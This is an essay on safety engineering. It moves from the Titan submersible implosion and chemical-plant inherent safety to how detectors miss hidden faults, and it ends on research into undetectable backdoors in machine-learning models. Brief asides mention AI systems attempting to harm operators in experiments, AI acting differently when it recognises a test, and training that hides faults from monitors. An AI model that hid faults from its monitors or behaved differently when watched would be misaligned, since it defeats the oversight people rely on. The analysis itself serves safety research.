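OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called *Titan*. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes at the ends, which made it lighter and gave the passengers more room. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, no other carbon-fibre hull is known to have carried people on deep-ocean dives.

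According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), people aboard Titan heard cracking sounds on several dives in 2019, and an employee then noticed a hairline crack in its first hull. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition to the *Titanic*, and OceanGate dismissed him shortly afterwards. But the company still cancelled the expedition, and it condemned the hull after further tests.

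OceanGate used a different form of carbon fibre for the second hull. Two one-third-scale models failed, or nearly failed, well short of the *Titanic*'s depth because the carbon fibre had wrinkled. The builders then switched to curing the cylinder in five separate layers, but OceanGate never tested a model made this way. It put the full-size hull through four deep pressure tests, made some shallow dives, and then began its expeditions. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says normal practice would be to put full-scale models through hundreds or possibly thousands of cycles. When a contractor asked about modelling fatigue in the hull, OceanGate replied that its acoustic monitoring would detect damage in real time.

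This left a very large uncertainty. The Canadian investigators calculated that a flawless cylinder would have used less than 0.00001% of its fatigue life before the final dive. Based on the weakest sample from an offcut of the real cylinder, the figure could have been more than 82%.

Eight acoustic sensors picked up the sound of breaking fibres, and sixteen strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed, mainly for analysis after a dive. According to a former director of engineering, 30 loud events on one dive triggered a yellow warning, and 50 triggered a red one, at which the pilot was to abort. The National Transportation Safety Board says that OceanGate based these levels on the cracked first hull and the later scale models, none of which had the second hull's layered construction. The count went back to zero for each dive, and the system was off between dives. Surfacing from the depth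 of the *Titanic* and getting everyone out took at least three and a half hours, and no test had shown that a warning would reliably come that long before a failure.

On 15 July 2022, as the *Titan* came up from the wreck on dive 80, people inside it and in a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. The acoustic sensors recorded a burst of activity, and some of the strain readings jumped. People on the expedition were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. The chief executive looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

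In a sound hull, strain rises in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, readings from some gauges departed from that line near the surface and returned to it further down. The American investigators think that layers of the hull had separated and responded independently until the water pressed them together. According to the Canadian investigators, strain at one gauge rose 21% more steeply between 10 and 300 metres than over the whole dive on a dive in August 2021. On 19 July 2022, four days after the bang, it rose 98% more steeply.

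OceanGate had these strain readings but plotted them against time, with depth as a separate line, which made dives hard to compare. The National Transportation Safety Board plotted strain against depth, as engineers normally do when studying how a material responds to load, and the change was visible.

The *Titan* returned to the *Titanic*'s depth on dives 81 and 82, and reached almost 3,000 metres on dive 83. OceanGate then left it uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland for part of the winter, where any water in the hull could have frozen. In 2023 a ship towed it through the open ocean instead of carrying it on deck. Because the hull had survived two full-depth dives after the bang, the American investigators concluded that something damaged it further, but they could not establish what. The monitors were off during storage and towing, and the next four dives went no deeper than ten metres.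 On 18 June 2023, on dive 88, the hull imploded about 3,350 metres down and killed all five people aboard.

### Which link failed

The strain gauges and the acoustic alarm had different jobs, and they have to be judged separately.

| Link | Strain readings after dive 80 | Acoustic alarm on the final dive |
|---|---|---|
| The fault gives a sign | Yes | Unknown |
| A sensor records it | Yes, on some working gauges | Unknown, because the implosion destroyed the data |
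| Someone reads it correctly | No | Doubtful, because the warning levels came from different hulls |
| A response exists | No rule for grounding the hull | Abort the dive at the red level |
| It comes in time | Eleven months were available | No test had shown that it would |

The strain readings failed at the third and fourth links. The National Transportation Safety Board concludes that OceanGate should have taken the hull out of service immediately after dive 80. The US Coast Guard's investigators also found that somebody should have analysed the data and acted on it during the 2022 expedition, according to HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster*. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cannot say whether the bang and the changed readings had the same cause, because nobody inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards, but OceanGate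 did not need to know the cause to stop diving.

OceanGate had no tested theory of how its hull would fail, and it had not decided in advance which readings would end the hull's service. In its earlier tests, the strain had typically departed from a straight line before a hull failed, so the company had some reason to take such a change seriously. But the departure began at different depths in different hulls, and the time from then until failure also varied. OceanGate also never tested a full-size hull to destruction, so it could not tell how many dives were left after a reading like this.

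A rule against diving after an unexplained bang or a lasting change in strain until someone had examined the hull could have made up for much of the missing theory. Applying it would have required only a comparison with earlier dives. But following it would have been expensive, because a proper examination meant taking the submersible apart. The hull was too thick for practical ultrasonic inspection, a coating covered the outside, and an insert blocked access to the inside. The company had one hull and paying customers, so it had a strong incentive to accept an innocent explanation.

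The same incentive had probably weakened the other links. To save money, OceanGate had skipped a scale model made by the multi-stage curing method. In 2018 it dismissed its director of marine operations, who disagreed with the chief executive about the *Titan*'s safety, and by 2023, according to the Canadian investigators, it lacked expertise in engineering and marine operations. Each factor in the product has to be conditional on the others because we can't assume that a company that has just saved money on testing will read a worrying graph as a typical company would.

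It is harder to say whether the acoustic alarm could have worked. On the final dive, a message that the crew had dropped two weights reached the ship about five seconds before the implosion. The American investigators call dropping weights at that depth standard procedure, while the Canadian investigators think the crew did it earlier than normal and cannot explain why. Even if the crew were reacting to an alarm, there is no evidence that they had anything like three and a half hours.

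In 2020, monitoring data from an OceanGate scale model clearly showed that the model was about to fail, and the company stopped the test. But in a 2015 test, the end dome of another model collapsed without any warning from the strain gauges, apparently because it had buckled. The National Transportation Safety Board thinks the *Titan*'s hull also failed by buckling, in one weakened area. An alarm during the dive may therefore have had little to detect until it was too late, even though strain readings from the previous summer showed that something had changed.

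The *Titan* is therefore a poor example of a hazard that gives no sign. The case is a test of the word "readable" in the first premise of the argument for prevention. OceanGate had a sign that a competent engineer could read, but nobody with the authority to act on it read it correctly.

### The *Titan* as an analogy for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare AI developers to OceanGate in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recount that David Lochridge, OceanGate's dismissed director of marine operations, had warned that monitoring was not enough because a catastrophic failure could happen in milliseconds. They conclude that warning signs are of little use to people who do not know how to read them or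 what to do about them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think OceanGate might have known which readings were dangerous if it had had a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls. They think AI developers are in a worse position, because nobody has a theory of how an AI's drives will change as it becomes more capable. For example, some AI systems have tried to kill their operators in laboratory experiments, and researchers cannot tell how much of this was role-play. Developers may dismiss each sign as probably not real, and they may be right most of the time.

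The official reports support much of this account. OceanGate did not know what its alarm levels meant for the second hull, and it had no plan for a bad strain reading. But a standard graph was enough to show investigators that the hull had changed, even without a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls. With the same hull and gauges, that graph and a rule for grounding the submersible would probably have saved five lives. The case therefore supports interpreting monitoring data better as well as being sceptical about monitoring.

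The sign looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, because the investigators knew that the hull had failed and that the bang on dive 80 deserved attention. The chief executive had also heard a sharp sound on dive 63, in July 2021, and the hull lasted almost two more years. A rule that grounded the *Titan* after every strange noise would have had a high false alarm rate. The change in strain after dive 80 was harder to dismiss because it was still there on the next three dives.

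Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument, which is that engineers usually learn to read signs through trial and error, and that humanity could not survive the errors in the case of superhuman AI. The history of aircraft fatigue fits the first half of this claim, since major rule changes followed fatal crashes. But engineers also learned without further deaths. After one Boeing 707 crashed, inspectors found cracks in dozens of other 707s, and a scale model can implode in a test tank without hurting anyone. AI developers can likewise study failures in weaker systems.

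Lessons from weak AI systems will help only if stronger systems fail in similar ways. OceanGate took its alarm levels from hulls of a different construction, Boeing relied on tests of a different tailplane, and both were wrong. Unlike a hull, an AI system might also behave differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Only evidence about AI, not the *Titan* case, can show how well these lessons will carry over.

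The accident does give some direct support to prevention. The National Transportation Safety Board named OceanGate's inadequate engineering process as the probable cause, and listed its flawed analysis of the monitoring data only as a contributing factor. The board also lists nine other crewed submersibles that could reach 4,000 metres, all designed and operated either to a military standard or under review by a classification society, which sets standards for ships. OceanGate could have followed established practice and built a hull of steel or titanium. Developers of superhuman AI have no comparably proven design, so the nearest equivalent would be not to build it yet.

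## How design lowers risk without finding the fault

Chemical engineers have worked out in some detail how to remove hazards instead of monitoring them. They began to study this systematically after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in June 1974.

The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, as a step in making nylon. According to *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (Edwards, 2014), the liquid ran through six large reactors at 155°C and ten times atmospheric pressure. When the fifth reactor leaked, staff took it out and joined the fourth to the sixth with temporary piping. The only drawing of the piping was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody pressure-tested the piping properly. It failed and released 40 tons of hot vapour, which exploded.

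A competent inspection would probably have condemned the piping. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, asked instead why the plant held so much cyclohexane. Only 6% of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, so the plant had to keep recycling the rest, which Kletz describes in *Inherently Safer Plants* as getting a series of "free rides". In *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, Murphy and Ackroyd (2024) accept that the badly engineered bypass was the main cause of the disaster, but add that the disaster would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, kept it below its normal boiling point, or had its control room further away.

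Kletz set out the general idea in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Inherent safety means avoiding a hazard, or keeping it too small to matter, so that nobody has to control it with added equipment. A hazard here is a property of a material or of the conditions in a plant, such as the toxicity of chlorine, not the event that releases it.

Fire protection shows how inherently safer design differs from other safeguards. The inherently safer choice is a material that does not burn. Fire insulation is "passive" protection, which works without anyone switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. An automatic water spray is "active" protection, which, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes, has to detect the danger first. The last resort is a spray that an operator turns on. In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, Kletz points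 out that a plant with automatic sprays depends less on its operators but more on the people who design, install, test and maintain the sprays.

### Four ways to shrink a hazard

Engineers now usually list four methods of inherently safer design, which are to minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Nitroglycerine makers minimised the amount of explosive in their reactors. In the old process, operators watched over stirred pots that held about a tonne, sitting on one-legged stools so they could not fall asleep. The pots sometimes exploded anyway. Their engineers asked why the pots had to be so large, where most engineers would have added instruments and automatic valves. They found that the chemicals reacted quickly but mixed slowly, so they built a fast-mixing reactor that holds about a kilogram and produces about as much as the old pots. A blast wall of reasonable size can protect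 the operator if that kilogram explodes. The flow of acid through the reactor also sucks in the glycerine, so if the acid slows down, the glycerine does too, without any sensor.

Kletz gives the purification of helium as an example of substitution. Some plants purify helium by passing it over very cold carbon. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen as an impurity, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel is less efficient but cannot burn, so a plant that uses it is safe from this explosion even if nobody notices the oxygen.

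Moderating a hazard means using a dangerous material in a milder form or under milder conditions. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) describes a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. This cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather.

Designers can simplify a plant by stacking the vessels vertically so that each feeds the next by gravity. Murphy and Ackroyd explain that this removes the pump, a possible source of leaks. Simplifying makes a release less likely but doesn't make it smaller, because the dangerous material is still there. A course for engineers from Sandia National Laboratories (2012), a US government research centre, therefore teaches that it is a weaker kind of inherent safety.

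### Bhopal and the unforeseen trigger

The worst accident in the history of the chemical industry happened in 1984 at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very toxic liquid, and reacted with it. The heat boiled the MIC, and the vapour escaped through a relief valve. The plant had a scrubber to clean such vapour and a flare to burn it, but the scrubber was not running, and workers had removed the corroded pipe to the flare. According to Edwards, at least 3,000 people died and more than 100,000 suffered permanent harm to their health.

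Accounts differ on how the water got in. Edwards suggests a leaky valve during the cleaning of nearby pipes, while Kletz thinks it may have been sabotage. An inherently safer design would not have depended on the answer. MIC was an intermediate, which the plant made and then turned into pesticide, and storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the MIC as it was made, Kletz writes, there would have been a few kilograms in a pipe instead of 100 tonnes in a tank. (Other accounts put the amount nearer 40 tonnes, which hardly affects the comparison.)

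One American manufacturer had been bringing in MIC by rail tank car from a plant 1,200 miles away. Within six months of Bhopal, it had a new process that made MIC on site and consumed it immediately, so the plant never held more than a few pounds. Edwards reports that the manufacturer had released no MIC since. The plant's safety does not depend on that record, because the leak would be small even if the whole stock escaped.

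A little algebra shows why this works against events that nobody has foreseen. Suppose engineers have thought of various ways that a tank might leak, with a combined probability of *k* a year, and that the ways they have not thought of have a combined probability of *u*. If a leak causes a loss *L*, the expected loss is about

(*k* + *u*)*L*.

Perfect safeguards against every foreseen leak would reduce this to *uL*, and nobody knows how large *u* is. Now suppose that the engineers add no safeguards but cut the stock to a thousandth, and that the loss falls in proportion. The expected loss is then (*k* + *u*)*L*/1,000. This is lower than *uL* whenever *u* is greater than *k*/999. So the smaller stock is better unless the unforeseen leaks, taken together, are less than about a thousandth as likely as the foreseen ones. Few engineers could honestly claim that. (The sum assumes that the change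 does not itself make leaks more likely, which is not always true.)

A designer has to know that a large stock of poison could do harm, but does not need to know what will release it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives this as the main reason to prefer inherent safety to added equipment. As long as flammable material is present, some unanticipated chain of events can ignite it.

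Added barriers depend on foreseeing the event. In 2008 a vessel exploded at an insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, which still stored methyl isocyanate (MIC). According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), debris struck a 6,700-gallon MIC tank that stood about 70 feet away behind a steel "blast mat". Murphy and Ackroyd count this as a success, because the plant's risk assessment had foreseen a nearby explosion and the shield held. But the Council also reports that federal investigators found debris could have hit a vent pipe and released MIC. The shield was enough only because of where the debris flew, which would have mattered far less if the plant had kept only a few pounds of MIC on site.

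Inherent safety is harder to apply when nobody knows that a material is dangerous. Hendershot describes a plant where workers had for more than 20 years left a heated pipe full of waste chemicals after each transfer. One weekend a faulty controller overheated the pipe, and it burst. Laboratory work traced the burst to a previously unknown decomposition reaction, promoted by water in the waste. Draining the pipe after each transfer, as the company later required, would have prevented the accident even if nobody knew about the reaction, but the company had no particular reason to require it before the accident.

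### Margins against what nobody can calculate

Inherent safety is part of a wider engineering tradition. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into four groups. The table gives an example from each group and shows whether it relies on a warning sign.

| Group | Example | Needs a sign of trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Using MIC as soon as the plant makes it | No |
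| Safety reserves | Building a bridge to bear twice its expected load | No |
| Safe failure | A train that stops when the driver lets go of a handle | Usually |
| Procedural safeguards | Training operators to cool a reactor that exceeds 75°C | Often |

Möller and Hansson explain these practices with a distinction from decision theory. People decide under "risk" when they know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and under "uncertainty" when they don't. Engineers may know how often a standard valve fails, but they cannot assign meaningful probabilities to how people will behave around a new machine or to kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. Hansson mentions drivers who went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes. They argue that safe design protects against both risk and uncertainty, whereas a probability calculation covers only risk.

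A safety factor shows how this can work. Suppose the heaviest load that engineers expect on a bridge is 1,000 tonnes, and they apply a safety factor of 2, so that by their calculations it can bear 2,000. Traffic then turns out 30% heavier than they expected, the steel is 20% weaker, and an error in their theory takes another 10% off the bridge's strength. The bridge can really bear

2,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,440 tonnes,

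and the load is 1,300 tonnes, so it stands. With a factor of 1.5 it could have borne only 1,080 tonnes and would have collapsed. The engineers did not need to find any of the three errors or estimate how likely they were.

But the margin is finite. If some unknown form of corrosion took off another 15%, the bridge could bear only 1,224 tonnes and would fall. Nobody can show that 2 is the right factor without knowing how likely such corrosion is. Engineers take the number from design codes, which presumably work best for structures like those already standing.

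A safety factor also has to apply to the right quantity. Hansson notes that each factor typically guards against one mechanism, so a structure may need one factor for bending and another for fatigue. The Comet's structure passed its strength test, but its fuselage still failed from fatigue. So a reserve covers an unknown mechanism only if that mechanism uses up the same reserve. Toxicologists have traditionally limited human exposure to a hundredth of the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals. That allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, but not for a harm that doesn't depend on the dose each person receives.

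Probabilities are still useful. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) find that probabilistic analysis is particularly good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. They recommend using it alongside safety factors, which they consider indispensable where no meaningful probability exists.

### A password file not worth stealing

Computer security has a version of the same idea, in which the threat is a thief instead of a leak. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

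If a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file to check them against, an attacker may be able to make it reveal them. This is true even if the programmer hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else, because the computer can still recover the passwords. Splitting the secret between seven hidden keys adds little protection, because an attacker who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and so will find the other five.

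The better solution is to store no passwords at all. A hash function, *h*, turns any text into a string of fixed length. It is easy to compute, but nobody has a practical way to reverse a good one. When a user chooses a password *w*, the computer stores only *h*(*w*). When someone later types *x*, the computer calculates *h*(*x*) and lets them in if it matches *h*(*w*). A thief who copies the file learns *h*(*w*) but can't log in by typing it, because the computer hashes it again and gets *h*(*h*(*w*)). The passwords can stay safe even if nobody stops or notices the theft.

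This still assumes that the hash function is one-way, that no attacker reads the password from the computer's memory as the user logs in, and that the password is hard to guess. A thief can hash a list of common passwords and look for matches in the file. Programmers make this harder by "salting", which means adding a different random string to each password before hashing it. A thief trying a billion guesses against a file of a million users computes a billion hashes without salts, but 10¹⁵ with them, because every guess has to be hashed again for each user. Salting doesn't protect users with easily guessed passwords, such as "password". Yudkowsky would also keep protecting the file, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function.

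Removing an assumption is especially valuable against an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Random tests at a billion a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might work one out.

Yudkowsky applies this thinking to AI as well. In his example, a system that improves itself by more than a set amount should stop until a programmer has checked it, so that safety does not depend on an operator pressing a button in time. The system must still measure its improvement correctly, so the proposal is detection with an automatic response. Retraining an AI model to remove an undiscovered backdoor (a concealed trigger for bad behaviour) would be closer to hashing, if it worked.

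### Chlorofluorocarbons

The main objection to inherent safety is that a safer replacement may have a hidden fault of its own, as CFCs did. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive, or flammable hydrocarbons. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced CFCs to eliminate these hazards, a model substitution by Kletz's later standards.

The 1974 hypothesis about ozone came from the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. They reasoned that, because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, the gases would drift up to the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there would split off chlorine atoms (Cl), which would attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

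Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so the harm would extend to people who had never owned a refrigerator. In 1985 British scientists reported measurements showing that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which led to the phase-out of CFCs.

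The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the stratosphere, and no safety factor for toxicity would have prevented that. Chemists found the fault through theory and measurement, and the redesign came afterwards. Even in later projects, a substitute could solve one problem and add to another. Sandia's course includes a plant in Portugal that made and used phosgene, a poison gas. Dow Chemical bought the plant after Bhopal, cut the largest single stock on the site from 50 tonnes to one, and reduced the risk to the public by several orders of magnitude. Corrosion had been letting water into the process, so the engineers also replaced the water used for direct cooling with other fluids, including Freon 114, a CFC.

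Defenders of inherent safety reply that they never promised safety in general. In an introduction published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Hendershot explains that a process can be called inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. On this view, CFCs were and still are inherently safer than ammonia with respect to poisoning and fire. Hendershot also tells designers to check for hazards again after every change, since any change can create new ones. Kletz had likewise written that such designs did not guarantee complete safety, and he had not asked for a ban on large stocks.

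The reply answers the objection that CFCs refute inherent safety, but only by narrowing the claim made for inherent safety. A fresh search for hazards would not have helped in the 1930s, when nobody had thought of ozone loss. Inherent safety protects well against unknown triggers of a known hazard, but much less well against unknown hazards.

Design can still help somewhat, because some methods introduce fewer unknown risks than others. Substitution brings in a new material that may have unknown properties, while using less of a familiar material usually does not. Hendershot mentions home refrigerators that run on as little as 120 grams of isobutane, a flammable hydrocarbon of the kind that CFCs replaced. A fire is still possible, but the hazard is small and well understood.

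New designs also lack an operating record. Kletz quotes a writer in a nuclear industry magazine who argued in 1989 that building on proven reactors would bring quicker results, with more confidence, than developing radically new ones. Kletz answers that people could have used the same argument to tell George Stephenson to breed better horses instead of building locomotives. That is a fair point about progress, but a new design still has no years of operation behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car airbags, which engineers tested on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. Airbags still injured people when they came into wide use, and engineers reduced the injuries by studying real accidents. An airbag is an active device, but new designs that are inherently safer also need to be monitored in use.

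### Moving risk to other people

A design can also lower the risk to one group by raising it for another. When a company pays a contractor to carry out a dangerous step, the hazard moves from the company's site to the contractor's workers and neighbours. A water company that replaces liquefied chlorine with bleach protects people from a cloud of poison gas, but Edwards notes that it may need more truckloads, which would add traffic.

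Changing the size of a container can have the same effect. Suppose a plant replaces a one-tonne cylinder of toxic gas with twenty 50-kilogram cylinders, and each connection has the same small chance, *c*, of releasing all the gas in the cylinder. The expected release is the same with either size, because *c* × 1,000 kilograms equals 20 × *c* × 50 kilograms. The worst leak is one-twentieth as large, so it may never reach the houses outside the fence. But the worker who connects the cylinders faces twenty times as many chances of a leak, and 50 kilograms may be enough to kill someone standing beside the cylinder.

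Sandia's course warns engineers that "inherently safer" does not necessarily mean lower risk, and gives this increase in connections as one reason. The course follows a definition written for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010, under which anyone who calls a technology inherently safer has to say what they are comparing it with, which hazards they mean, where those hazards are and who might be affected.

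## Faults that hide from the detector

Screening can also shift risk from faults that a test catches to faults that it misses. Suppose a company builds 1,000 systems, and 100 of them have a fault. Eighty of the faults are visible, meaning the company's test catches them 95% of the time. The other 20 are hidden, and the test catches them only 5% of the time. If the test never rejects a sound system, it rejects 77 systems, 76 with visible faults and one with a hidden fault. Four systems with visible faults and 19 with hidden faults get through.

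Of the systems that passed the test, 2.5% are faulty, compared with 10% of all systems before it. But hidden faults make up 83% of the faults that remain, up from 20%. The test doesn't help a buyer who worries only about hidden faults, because 2.1% of the systems that passed have one, compared with 2.0% of all systems before the test.

The test's past record also becomes misleading. It caught 77 of the 100 faults, a sensitivity of 0.77. If the company repeats the test on the systems that passed, it can expect to catch nearly all of the four visible faults but only about one of the 19 hidden ones, which is a sensitivity of 0.21 across the 23 remaining faults. An inspector who relied on 0.77 would expect about five faults to remain after the second round, but there would be about 18.

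### Adjusting systems until they pass

Few companies would scrap all 77 rejected systems. Their engineers would adjust each one and test it again until it passed. Suppose that an adjustment cures the fault 80% of the time, and otherwise only changes it so that the test no longer picks it up. About 62 of the 77 systems then become sound, and about 15 go into service with newly hidden faults. The total number of faults falls from 100 to about 38, but the number of hidden faults rises from 20 to about 34. (This ignores the few newly hidden faults that the retest would catch.)

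Whether testing and adjustment reduce the total harm depends on how much worse a hidden fault is than a visible one. Let *V* be the expected harm from a visible fault that reaches service, and *H* the expected harm from a hidden one. The total expected harm is 80*V* + 20*H* without testing, and about 4*V* + 34.4*H* with testing and adjustment. Testing and adjustment therefore reduce the harm if 76*V* is greater than 14.4*H*, that is, if a hidden fault does less than about 5.3 times as much harm as a visible one. This limit depends heavily on how often an adjustment only hides the fault.

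| Adjustments that only hide the fault | Faults left | Hidden faults left | Better than no testing if *H*/*V* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| 20% | 38 | 34 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 62 | 58 | 2.0 |

If every fault that reaches service causes the same loss *L*, testing and adjustment reduce the expected loss from 100*L* to about 38*L*. But suppose the company also monitors the systems in service for the same signs that the test uses. Engineers can then avert the loss from 90% of visible faults but only 5% of hidden ones, so *V* is 0.1*L* and *H* is 0.95*L*. The expected loss is now 27*L* with no testing before release and about 33*L* with testing and adjustment. The adjusted systems have far fewer faults but do more harm, because some adjustments turned faults the monitor would have caught into faults it misses.

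Scrapping the rejected systems would reduce the expected loss to about 18*L*, but the company would lose 77 systems. If it adjusts them instead, it gains four sound systems for every extra hidden fault, which is probably worthwhile for office printers but not for nuclear reactors.

The company cannot learn from its test how often the adjustments work, because a system passes whether its fault is fixed or only hidden. To find out, the company would have to take some adjusted systems apart or run a different kind of test that was not used in making the adjustments. Developers who train an AI system against a detector of bad behaviour face the same problem.

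### Chance, selection and intent

Some faults are hidden by chance. The crack in the Dan-Air tailplane happened to be where the inspectors' methods could not find it. The choice of inspection method does not affect where metal cracks, so if inspectors miss 5% of cracks this year, they will probably miss about 5% next year, as long as airlines use the aircraft in the same way. Past sensitivity figures are therefore a reasonable guide for faults of this kind.

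Screening can also unintentionally leave behind mostly faults that the test misses, as in the example of the 1,000 systems. The sensitivity measured before screening is then too high for the systems that remain. Inspectors can correct the figure if they know the new mix of faults, or measure it again by thoroughly examining a sample of the systems that passed.

A detector's past success rate is least reliable when an agent intends to hide from it. According to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), attackers commonly use AI to write emails that get past companies' spam filters. A filter that caught 99% of last year's spam may catch much less this year because the senders have been working on ways around it.

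A sensitivity figure is an average over the faults that happened to occur. Suppose a detector catches nine kinds of fault 99% of the time and a tenth kind 10% of the time. If all ten are equally common, its sensitivity is 0.90. But an agent who knows about the weakness will use only the tenth kind, which lowers the sensitivity to 0.10. The detector's worst case is therefore what matters, and its owners may never have found it. Their records will not help much, because they contain only the attempts that somebody eventually discovered. An AI system that recognises tests would pose the same problem.

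The computing power available to the attacker and the defender also matters. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) considers attackers who design inputs to make a model give wrong answers. It proves that, for learnable classification tasks and a given level of computing power *S*, either some attacker with about *S* can fool every defender with much less than √*S*, using inputs that the defender cannot tell from ordinary ones, or some defender with about *S* can withstand every attacker with much less than √*S*, or both. Under cryptographic assumptions, it also proves that for some tasks with many valid answers, a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input can succeed where no fixed model would.

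### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that, in some settings, a deliberately hidden fault can evade every practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can test the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering an application. The company could then sell loan approvals. The bank's test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because ordinary applications hardly ever contain the right alteration.

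In the formal definition, a classifier is a function *h* that gives each input the label +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. One trains a classifier *h̃* and produces the secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ that gets the opposite label, *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security.

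The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from a classifier that an honest company would have trained. Any such algorithm is a detector, with a sensitivity *d* to backdoored classifiers and a false alarm rate *f* on honest ones. Undetectability means that for every efficient detector, the difference

|*d* − *f*|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of *n*. A detector that flags 95% of backdoored classifiers must therefore flag almost exactly 95% of honest ones as well, so a flag tells the bank nothing.

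The strength of the result depends on how much access the detector has to the model. A "black-box" detector can only submit inputs and receive the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as the hash function protecting a password file is supposed to be. Nobody has proved that any exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

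A "white-box" detector gets a complete description of the model, including every weight. For this kind of detector, the proofs cover only two particular ways of training networks with a single hidden layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two grid points, are hard even for quantum computers. The other assumes that it is hard to detect a certain kind of faint pattern in high-dimensional data, a problem called sparse principal component analysis (PCA). In both cases, the dishonest trainer can use the prescribed data and training algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers, so a bank that verified everything except the randomness would find nothing wrong.

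These theorems show that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn from those examples when to misbehave, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get. Kaneko also treats reconstructing the rule as a separate problem from detecting or removing a backdoor.

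*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the 2022 result for a class of networks with many layers, with a guarantee that holds even against detectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the difference between *d* and *f* is then at most about √(*m*/*n*) for every detector, so a hundredfold compression would limit it to roughly 0.1. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can efficiently find such pairs without the secret. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which extends the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers that are already trained.

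Bogdanov and colleagues point out that people without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find alterations that work better than the ones the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner less of an advantage than it seemed to.

A detector might do better by waiting until someone uses the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function and then receives a random input, the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a small share, *ε*, of other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

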